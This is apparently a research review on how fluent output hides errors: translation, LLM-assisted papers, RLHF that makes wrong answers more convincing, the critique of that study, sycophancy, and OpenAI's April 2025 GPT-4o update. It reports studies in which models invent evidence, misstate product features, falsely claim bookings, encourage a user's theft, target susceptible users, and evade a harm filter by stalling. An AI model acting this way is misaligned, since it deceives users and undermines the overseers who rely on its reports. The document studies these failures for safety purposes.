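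Xiao and colleagues ran a larger test at a language museum in Washington, D.C., where 452 visitors read short Spanish messages with English translations. They rated each translation and chose which of two pictures matched the Spanish. Visitors with good Spanish noticed every type of error, while those with some Spanish noticed disfluent translations but not fluent ones with the wrong meaning. Visitors with no Spanish noticed neither, although English speakers had spotted the disfluent sentences in an earlier check of the materials. Those with no Spanish often relied on the translations because they had no other way to decide, not because they assumed the translations were correct. Only 36 visitors had good Spanish and 63 had none, so the results for these groups are less certain. The researchers also produced some of the errors by altering the Spanish, so the study does not show how often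 such errors occur in normal use.

Editors who know both languages can also miss errors in a fluent translation. Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, asked 28 Japanese university students to correct Google's neural translation of a 486-word English text. In 2014, 43 similar students had corrected a statistical machine translation of the same text.

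| | Statistical system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the machine translation | 31 | 10 |
| Share of them that students corrected | 77.7% | 68% |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The students corrected a smaller share of the neural system's errors, but their finished translations had fewer than half as many errors as those from 2014. The share would have had to fall to about 31% for them to leave as many errors as in 2014. If it had stayed at 77.7%, they would have left 2.2 errors instead of 3.2, so any loss of visibility accounts for about one extra error per text. Even that effect is uncertain, because in the conclusion Yamada treats the difference in correction rates as not significant, and the experiment compares different students on only one text.

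Students most often missed an error in a sentence about Gil Amelio, then the head of Apple, who "turned to NeXT Computer" after Apple failed to deliver a new operating system. In the Japanese translation, he moved to NeXT. This sentence accounted for 38% of the errors that students left in, and they edited it less than the average sentence. Yamada argues that the statistical system's errors were easier to fix because they were unlike the students' own, whereas the neural system mostly made the kind of mistranslation that students make.

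### Translation by language models

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues report in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) that the best translation systems matched or came close to human translators by 2025. They also prove that, near the limit of what any system can achieve, increasing naturalness must reduce accuracy. They call a system perfectly natural if no critic can reliably distinguish its output from ordinary text in the target language. Meeting this condition would also defeat a detector of machine text. The condition does not require the translation to preserve the original's meaning, so a system that ignored the original and printed random English sentences would be perfectly natural.

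Suppose translation systems must meet a minimum level of naturalness. Raising that minimum can't increase the highest accuracy available, because it can only rule systems out. The highest accuracy stays the same however high the minimum is set only if the most accurate system is already perfectly natural. Flamich and colleagues argue that this hardly ever happens, because what counts as natural English should not depend on the language someone is translating from. In their example, the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" becomes "My teacher is nice", which is natural but omits that the teacher is a woman. "My female teacher is nice" keeps this detail but sounds odd.

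Translation systems far from the limit can improve in accuracy and naturalness at once, as early ones did. Closer to the limit, a single quality score cannot show whether a developer has sacrificed accuracy for naturalness, so Flamich and colleagues want evaluators to report the two separately.

Some current systems produce many translations of each passage and choose one. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models compare the candidates in pairs and vote for the best. This worked clearly better in tests than scoring each candidate separately. But accuracy and fluency tend to conflict among translations of the same passage, so if the judging models favour fluency, this method could select a fluent mistake over an awkward but correct translation.

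### Scientific papers before and after language models

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online, usually before peer review. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from the repositories arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

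To identify papers written with a language model's help, the researchers compared word frequencies in abstracts from before ChatGPT with those in GPT-3.5's rewrites of the same abstracts. They then estimated the share of machine-modified sentences in each later abstract and classified a preprint as assisted if the share was above 10%. These classifications are noisy. The estimates correlated at 0.64 with GPTZero's scores on arXiv papers, but at only 0.15 to 0.30 across the three repositories with a detector based on Reinhart and colleagues' grammatical features. The method also misses papers whose authors heavily edited the model's text.

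The researchers measured writing complexity with an inverted Flesch score, which rises with words per sentence and syllables per word. As a proxy for quality, they recorded whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication for unassisted papers and a lower chance for assisted ones. The table shows the change in the odds of publication for 10 extra points of complexity, or roughly one more syllable in every eight words, calculated from the coefficients that Kusumegi and colleagues report.

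| | Unassisted papers | Assisted papers | Unassisted, adjusted for month and field | Assisted, adjusted for month and field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +4% | −9% | +2% | −2% |
| bioRxiv | +2% | −4% | +2% | −2% |
| SSRN | +8% | −5% | +6% | −3% |

Complexity was a weak sign of quality even in unassisted papers. The adjustment matters because a paper posted in spring 2024 had only a few months to be published before the data ended. On arXiv, the adjustment removes most of the negative association. The difference between assisted and unassisted papers remains statistically significant in all three repositories, so complex writing was no longer a sign of quality in assisted papers. The evidence that it had become a bad sign is weaker, because the adjusted declines are small.

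Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, showed a similar reversal. When complexity was 10 points higher, the average score was about 0.05 higher for unassisted papers and about 0.03 lower for assisted ones, on a scale from 1 to 10. The pattern also held for promotional words and syllables per word but was much weaker for sentence length, so it mainly concerns vocabulary.

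### The model's training and the author's choice

Training may explain part of this pattern, because it gives chat models an elaborate style that they can apply to both strong and weak research. If every author used a model in the same way, writing complexity would depend less on research quality and would be less associated with publication. The association would shrink towards zero, but this alone would not make it negative.

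If authors with weaker research leave more of the writing to a model, the most elaborate prose will tend to appear in the weakest papers. Reviewers who dislike machine-sounding prose could produce the same result even if the research were equally good. Kusumegi and colleagues did not randomly assign authors to use a model, so their data cannot separate these explanations. Such choices matter much less in Yamada's comparison, since the students had to work with whichever translation they received.

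Kusumegi and colleagues also warn that good prose is losing its value as a sign as the number of papers grows. They estimate that adopting a language model was associated with a 36.2% increase in an author's output on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, object that the study dates adoption from an author's first flagged paper. Authors are more likely to have a paper flagged in a month when they produce many, and the months before the first flag tend to be less productive because they contain no flagged papers. In a simple model where output never really changes, a detector that flags 30% of papers at random produces an apparent rise of −log(0.7), or about 0.36 on a logarithmic scale.

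Renault and colleagues then replaced the language-model detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find" in arXiv abstracts. The estimated rise was 0.37, compared with 0.36 with the detector. The original estimates are therefore weak evidence that language models made researchers more productive. This objection does not affect the results on writing and publication, which do not depend on when an author adopted a model.

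The evidence that quality improved is stronger for translation than for science. Yamada's neural translation had about a third as many major errors as the statistical one, and in Google's own test on simple sentences, neural translation made 60% fewer errors on average. Among scientists, Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters cited more books and more recent work. When they compared papers with the same first and last authors, the references were still more recent, but the increase in books was no longer significant. Citing newer work does not by itself make research better. The data also end before reasoning models arrived, and these can contribute much more to a paper than its wording.

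### What readers can check instead

A reader who doesn't know the original language can ask a language model to compare the translation with the original and mark errors of meaning. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) finds that, on some tasks, models agree with human annotators about as well as the annotators agree with each other. Agreement varies widely with the language pair, the subject and the annotation scheme. Human annotators are also unreliable, so a model that agrees with them may still be wrong. It is safer to use a different model from the one that chose the translation, because that one may favour the same mistakes again.

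A reader of a scientific paper can check whether the cited works exist and support its claims. Kusumegi and colleagues counted only citations they could confirm as real, so their results cannot show how often models invent references. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports that Mathijs de Vaan, one of Kusumegi's co-authors, is studying invented citations in a separate project.

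Checking the methods takes more time and expertise. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that specialised AI reviewers could look for inconsistent methods and verify claims, though they are unsure whether this would help editors focus on substance or create new problems. They also warn that editors who can no longer rely on the prose may turn to an author's reputation and institution. That would hurt many of the researchers who gain most from help with their English.

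## Training on human approval and the persuasiveness of wrong answers

RLHF rewards human approval directly, whereas a translation system that imitates human examples becomes fluent as a by-product. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers before and after RLHF, and found that wrong answers became harder to catch. They described their method as a standard RLHF pipeline, and others took the result as evidence about ordinary training. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape behaviour, calls the result a "real-world demonstration" of its argument.

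In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR 2026 blog track), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found faults that undermine much of that reading. The human measurements are still valid, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary training than they first seemed.

### Correctness, approval and the training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities. True correctness is what the developer wants, for example that a program works on every valid input. Human judgement is whether an evaluator, who usually has little time, thinks the output is correct. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that judgement, usually a reward model.

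Evaluators overlook subtle mistakes and tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model trained on their choices learns these biases and can add its own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on features such as length, jargon and vagueness, and found that the models' preferences differed from those of most people in 39.4% of evaluations.

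A model can score well with its reward model while producing outputs that people can see are bad. In one older case, researchers trained a summarisation model on an automatic score and got barely readable summaries, which any reader could reject. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained on a substitute for people's judgements, rather than the judgements themselves, would also fool people.

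Some algebra shows when that is likely. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that an evaluator approves, and f the share of wrong answers that the evaluator approves, known as the false positive rate. Total approval is then

A = c·t + (1 − c)·f

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the evaluator approves 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 55%. If the model raises its share of correct answers from 50% to 70%, approval rises to 61%. If it instead makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that the evaluator approves 60% of them, approval rises to 65%. Training on approval favours the change that gains more approval relative to how hard it is to learn.

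If the evaluator cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all, t equals f, and getting more answers right does not raise approval. When almost every answer is already correct, making wrong answers more persuasive raises approval very little, because there are few of them. The same formula applies when the approval comes from a reward model.

### Two tasks with known answers

The first task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept only the correct option and the wrong one that had attracted the most votes. The model had to choose one and argue for it. They started from Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, fine-tuned on 531 examples of answers with arguments.

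They then trained this model against two reward models in separate runs. One was specific to the task and had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. The other was general and had learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and pick the one they prefer.

The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. The starting model was Deepseek-Coder, which also had 7 billion parameters and had been fine-tuned on reference solutions.

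The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how evaluators worked in a pilot study. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest APPS tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). True correctness correlated less well with the verdicts (0.49).

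The researchers hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance platform Upwork to judge the answers to questions. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after training. An output counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

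### What the evaluators missed

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but approval rose in all of them.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
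| Wrong outputs approved, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last two rows cover only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise.

The figures also show where the extra approval went. Adding the approval rate to the error rate counts every correct answer once and every approved wrong answer twice. The share of all answers that are both wrong and approved is therefore

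(approval + error rate − correctness) / 2

Wen and colleagues report that with the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points, the evaluators' error rate rose by 7.4 and correctness fell by 1.8. The share of answers that were both wrong and approved therefore rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2, or 9.3 points, which accounts for nearly all of the rise in approval.

Most evaluators made more errors after the model was trained than before (71%, 76% and 90% of them in the three settings), so a few gullible ones could not have produced this result. They also put in at least as much effort after training. Those judging answers to questions used their full three minutes in both conditions, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The statistical evidence is weakest for programs, where there were only ten evaluators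 and the increase in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049).

Wen and colleagues also read the evaluators' explanations, which show how evaluators had recognized the starting model's wrong answers. Some of its arguments began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. It also invented evidence that was irrelevant or made no sense. The trained model still invented evidence, but that evidence fitted its argument. On a question about open-access publishing, it made up economic statistics, which the evaluator gave as a reason for agreeing. Evaluators also became more certain of some wrong answers.

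Training also removed similar signs of error from programs. Evaluators often looked first for lines that would crash in unusual cases, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model wrote fewer of these. Its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators found them hard to read and had to rely on the tests. In one case, the evaluator caught the error in the starting model's program, which was clearly laid out and passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but missed the error in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

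As a check, the researchers trained models directly on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the items. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the substitute rewards. On the questions, this training did not improve the arguments, and evaluators often chose "not sure". The imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore seems to have caused most of the damage.

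### A probe that caught only planted deception

A probe that inspects a model's internal activations might detect errors that readers can't see. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built one in 2024 to catch "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to misbehave when a trigger appears. The probe compares a model's activations when the model answers "yes" to being a helpful AI with those when it answers "no". It then measures which of the two the activations for a new output resemble more. It detected a sleeper agent's flawed programs with an AUROC of 99.3%.

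Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own trained model. They added a small neural network to improve it and searched over many settings, but the best version did little better than guessing. The method worked much less well here than a test on planted deception had suggested.

One possible reason is that a sleeper agent switches between two kinds of behaviour, and the switch leaves a trace in its activations. When a model has only learned a more convincing style, its activations may not differ between right and wrong answers, particularly if it lacks the information to identify the wrong ones. In that case, better probes would not help much.

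### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on the study. They reran its question-answering code with the general reward and again saw the reward rise and correctness fall. They did not repeat the human evaluation. But they found that their trained models each chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published already chose B for 88.5% of the questions.

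The code turned out to cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average story's length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and in about 86–88% of examples it classified the shortened one as lacking enough information to settle the question. Llama 2's context window was too small for the longest stories, but it could hold more than eight times as much text as the model received.

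The reward models scored each argument using the question, the two options and the argument itself, without any of the story. Wen and colleagues list these inputs in an appendix table, but Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never explains this choice or mentions the shortened stories.

Together, these faults leave the model being trained little chance of raising its reward by answering correctly. Without the story, a reward model can barely distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one, so t is close to f and being correct adds almost nothing to the reward. The model being trained is also missing most of the story, so it can seldom work out the correct answer anyway, but it can still learn to argue well for a guess.

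The run on true correctness complicates this slightly, because the model's correctness improved. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model must have found something useful in them or in the options. But that run rewarded correctness directly, which the substitute rewards could barely do.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the experiment that used the general reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original set-up, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

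They also ran a version with the new model and prompts but again without the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. However, they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell, the pattern they had defined as reward hacking. Either the new model or the new prompts must have removed that pattern, and they did not test which.

### What the repaired experiment leaves open

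The repaired experiment covers one of the three settings and had no human evaluators, partly because each run took eight expensive graphics processors about three days. It therefore shows that correctness can improve under this kind of training, but not whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. That could happen even without reward hacking by their definition, for example if accuracy stayed level while the arguments improved.

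Besides restoring the missing text, the repair added a safeguard against invented quotations. The new prompts marked each quotation that a checker had found in the story and instructed the reward model not to trust the rest. Inventing evidence had been one of the original model's most effective techniques, so the experiment tested a judge better equipped to detect it as well as a corrected pipeline.

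Even so, a gain in accuracy this large could outweigh a considerable rise in the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve. Suppose that share rises from 46.7% before training to 70.2% afterwards, as it did with the original general reward. If accuracy also rises from 49% to 72%, evaluators would approve about 20 wrong answers in every 100 answers, down from about 24. They would have to approve 85% of wrong answers after training for the number to return to 24. These figures come from two different experiments, so the calculation only illustrates the trade-off.

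The programming experiment had milder faults. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This limit could encourage dense code, which would partly explain why evaluators found the programs hard to read. They did not rerun this experiment with the faults fixed.

### The authors' reply

The version of the critique posted in December 2025 includes a reply from researchers on the original study. They answer that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software. They concede that the leading laboratories may be able to afford training on long texts, but say that many other companies may not.

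The researchers say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate supervisors who don't have time to check a long document. Earlier research on weak supervision also used judges without access to the full text.

The researchers call their study a "model organism", a term for a model that researchers give a flaw in order to study it. The flaws in the reward were part of the design, but nobody prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. For this reason, and because the reward model differed considerably from the human evaluators, they consider the effect on those evaluators unintended.

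The argument about weak supervision has some merit. Most people take about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens, and the evaluators had three minutes. Real raters often approve work they could not have checked. But the evaluators could search the story for a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the earlier research had other help, including debates between opposing sides and a tool that verified quotations.

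Weak supervision also does not explain why the model being trained should lack the story. A developer could realistically have a well-informed model and a busy supervisor, but if the model had to answer questions about a text it had mostly not received, the developer would normally want to fix that.

The reply about intent changes what the study is evidence for. Wen and colleagues presented their result as the unintended product of a standard pipeline and contrasted it with experiments that used rewards designed to be hacked. A model organism can show that an effect is possible and help researchers study it, but it can't show how often the effect occurs in ordinary training.

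### What survives

Training on human approval still gives models an incentive to make wrong answers persuasive whenever evaluators accept some wrong answers. This follows from the formula for approval, and Chandna and colleagues do not dispute it. They accept that the incentive has already affected products trained on user feedback, and they think the risk is plausible for future models. The incentive is strongest where the model often fails and the evaluator can't tell, which is more common in difficult work than in routine work.

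The human measurements also remain valid, although the faults in the code change the explanation for why the trained model was so convincing. In one setting, people approved 70.2% of its wrong answers, with the passage in front of them and money at stake. They did not become suspicious as their accuracy fell. A developer who relied on such evaluators would have seen approval rise by 9.4 points and concluded that the model had improved.

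The experiment on questions does not support the claim about standard practice. Because the story was missing on both sides, the experiment cannot show what RLHF does when a model can learn the right answer, and the repaired version suggests the opposite. The reported effect is probably also too large.

The programming result is more reliable, because its reward depended partly on whether the program worked and the model received most of the problem descriptions whole. In the December version of their critique, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll write that they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the effect there. But the reward came from two simple tests that the researchers had chosen to match the evaluators' habits, not from a model of human preferences. The model became good at passing the simple tests that people write, so the result is better evidence about training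 on weak tests than about RLHF.

### Later studies of raters

Researchers could settle the matter directly by repairing all three settings and having people judge the outputs before and after training. Later studies have measured related things, including how reliable raters' choices are.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people compare texts and then secretly swapped some of their choices. Participants missed 91% of the swaps. This suggests that asking raters to confirm their earlier choices is a poor way to find mistakes in preference data. The 91% is not an error rate for ordinary preference labels, because the experiment introduced the swaps deliberately.

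Wu also corrupted half of the preference labels for a reward model and used that model to pick the best of several answers. The picks were no better than random, yet the reward model's scores kept rising. A developer watching those scores would have had no warning that the selection had stopped working.

Raters may also penalise useful signs. When a model catches its own mistake and changes course mid-solution, the reader learns where the difficulty lies. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) used Google's Gemini models as stand-ins for human raters and gave them pairs of correct answers, one with such backtracking and one without. The models preferred the answer without backtracking, even in a comparison that controlled for length. One model preferred it by 74–78% to 19% on a set of benchmark questions. Training on such preferences would favour solutions that show no sign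 of a mistake, though human raters might be more tolerant of backtracking.

### When the model has the facts and the rater does not

In the original QuALITY experiment, both the model and its judge lacked information. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case where only the judge lacked it. They trained small Llama models as shopping assistants, with a larger Llama model playing the customer. The assistant had a table of each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer chose whether to buy and rated the service before finding out whether the product was suitable.

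The researchers scored each purchase separately. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product. In the main experiment, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the average score fell below zero, so customers would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

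In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same group tested what such assistants say about a feature the customer wants. They varied whether the assistant's data showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left this unknown. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| What the data showed | Said the product had it, before | Said the product had it, after | Said it was uncertain, before | Said it was uncertain, after |
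|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

The three cases were equally common in the test. Before training, the assistant's data supported 73% of its claims that the product had the feature. Afterwards, the data supported only 39%, barely more than the 33% expected if the assistant had always said yes. Customers also lost the assistant's admissions of uncertainty, which had been a reliable sign that they should check for themselves.

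Liang and colleagues estimated the model's internal belief from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the same feature. They concluded that training had left the model's beliefs about as accurate as before but had made its claims follow those beliefs less closely. Internal probes are more promising here than for a model arguing about a story it has not received, because there is a difference between belief and claim to detect.

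These experiments used small models and simulated customers, in a setting where a false claim had no consequences until after the rating. *Machine Bullshit* also included two studies with people, of 1,200 and 300 participants, which tested whether an AI judge recognised misleading rhetoric as people do. They did not test whether training had made false claims harder to spot. The participants hardly agreed about which answers were misleading, with scores of 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

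Liang and colleagues also tested collecting the rating later as a remedy. Another model simulated what would happen after the purchase, and the customer rated the service only after learning the outcome, so a false promise earned a bad rating. Satisfaction and the purchase score then rose together during training. In an online study with real users, assistants trained this way also produced better outcomes and higher satisfaction than those trained on immediate ratings.

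Like the repaired QuALITY experiment, this method works by giving the judge more information, which widens the gap between t and f. It suits cases where the outcome soon becomes clear. A customer can see that a television lacks 8K resolution, but users of a program that fails on one input in a thousand may still be satisfied when they rate it.

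## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. Users in a small trial had liked the new version, but OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a false belief that the user's prompt reveals. OpenAI used the word more broadly, for a model that puts pleasing its user ahead of helping them honestly.

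### What OpenAI changed and what it missed

OpenAI published two accounts of the update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) criticised that account as "relatively thin" but welcomed the much longer second one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a change in how ChatGPT used its memory of each user, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

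A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward gives a flattering reply 1 point less than a candid one, while user ratings give it 3 points more. If ratings have a weight of 0.2 relative to the primary reward, the flattering reply scores 0.4 points lower overall. At a weight of 0.4 it scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to favour it. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or any experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

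Before its release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. The results were also positive in an A/B test, which compared the ratings and usage of people given the new model with those of people on the old one. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the model because users in the A/B test liked it.

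The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to let behaviour and personality problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also planned optional early trials of some updates and promised to announce even subtle changes. In its earlier account, it had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

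### Approval as both reward and evidence

OpenAI used user ratings to help train the update and then to help justify releasing it. If OpenAI had kept the ratings out of training, a rise in thumbs-up ratings would have been better evidence that the model had improved. Once training rewards thumbs-up ratings, they can rise because the model has become more useful or more agreeable.

Like passing MacDermott's alignment test, passing the A/B test is weaker evidence once training has targeted what the test measures. Running the test on new users guards against a model that has memorised the old users' tastes, but it doesn't solve this problem, because new users may like flattery just as much.

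Meta published figures for a similar case in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply from Meta's chatbot a heart emoji, called a Love reaction. Across ten earlier models, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in live tests. The researchers proposed using the score alongside other checks to block bad releases, and they also used it as a reward in training. The table compares three models that differ only in the weight of that reward.

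| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart, or Love reaction, at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not asked to leave. The reward model had correctly predicted that Love reactions would rise, but they became a less reliable sign of a good conversation. The worst of the three models would have ranked highest on a test that counted only Love reactions.

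A live test is more informative when it measures something other than the reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes 15 versions of a model for social chat characters, reports one failure that appeared in such a test. The reward model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% on internal prompts. In the live test, people who used the characters did so 2.9% less. The developers now treat a large gap between the two rates as a warning and try to keep both below 65%. However, their live test measured engagement, which flattery might well increase.

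### The case for listening to users

In the experiments on misleading answers, approval came from paid annotators, who usually judge replies to somebody else's question. Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share the priorities of ordinary users. Users know what they wanted and often find out whether the advice worked. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

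User ratings are also somewhat linked to longer-term behaviour. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, a 10-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people may return to a chatbot for reasons that are bad for them.

Real use also reveals problems that experts did not think to test for. Users' reactions helped OpenAI recognise the sycophancy within two days of full release, and the company learned from the episode how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. These are reasons to collect user feedback and take it seriously, but not necessarily to train on it.

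User ratings are a sparse reward, since only about 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages received a heart, and the people who leave them may be unusual. The model also knows something about the user who will rate it, so it can adapt to each person. By contrast, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally knows nothing about the particular annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators tend to share.

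### A model that singled out susceptible users

Williams and colleagues tested this danger with simulated users five months before the GPT-4o update. They started with a small Llama 3 model that Meta had already trained for safety. It discussed personal problems like a therapist, made bookings, gave advice on risky decisions and answered political questions. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the Llama model on both.

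Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking tool always failed, but users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim it had made the booking. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medicines from work to sell. The model called the plan clever and explained how to avoid notice.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded such replies. The researchers then made most of the therapy users reward good advice instead. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and behaved properly with the rest. The susceptible users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to distinguish the groups when their profiles differed only in whether the person liked red or blue. When both groups opened with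 identical messages and the model had to infer from the conversation who was susceptible, 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% with the others.

An average over all users would barely show this. If every conversation with the susceptible 2% is harmful and no others are, a random sample of 100 conversations will contain about two harmful ones. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the model trained with 2% susceptible users and the original model.

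Two safeguards worked poorly:

- **Adding safety examples.** Even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. They did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which made it look safer than it was.
- **Filtering the training data.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations that it judged harmful. This often helped, but the booking model switched from lying to putting people off, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions explained that users could not see the tool's errors.

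The filter recognised most of the harmful therapy conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. The experiment used a weak model by current standards, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how many real users would give them.

### What later studies found with real users

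*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) looked for related harms in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It counted conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. A severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common kind of severe case, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

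In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users had visibly adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or judgement against their own values, often because they already regretted doing so. Ratings can therefore help identify harms that users have noticed, but users may give a thumbs-up to a harmful reply if they haven't noticed the harm. The study could not show how the same people would have rated a different reply.

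A trained reward model can also favour different replies than raw user ratings do. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit these harms, then used a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to choose the best. Its choices were about as likely to be harmful as a random reply, so it neither amplified the problem, as user ratings might have, nor corrected it.

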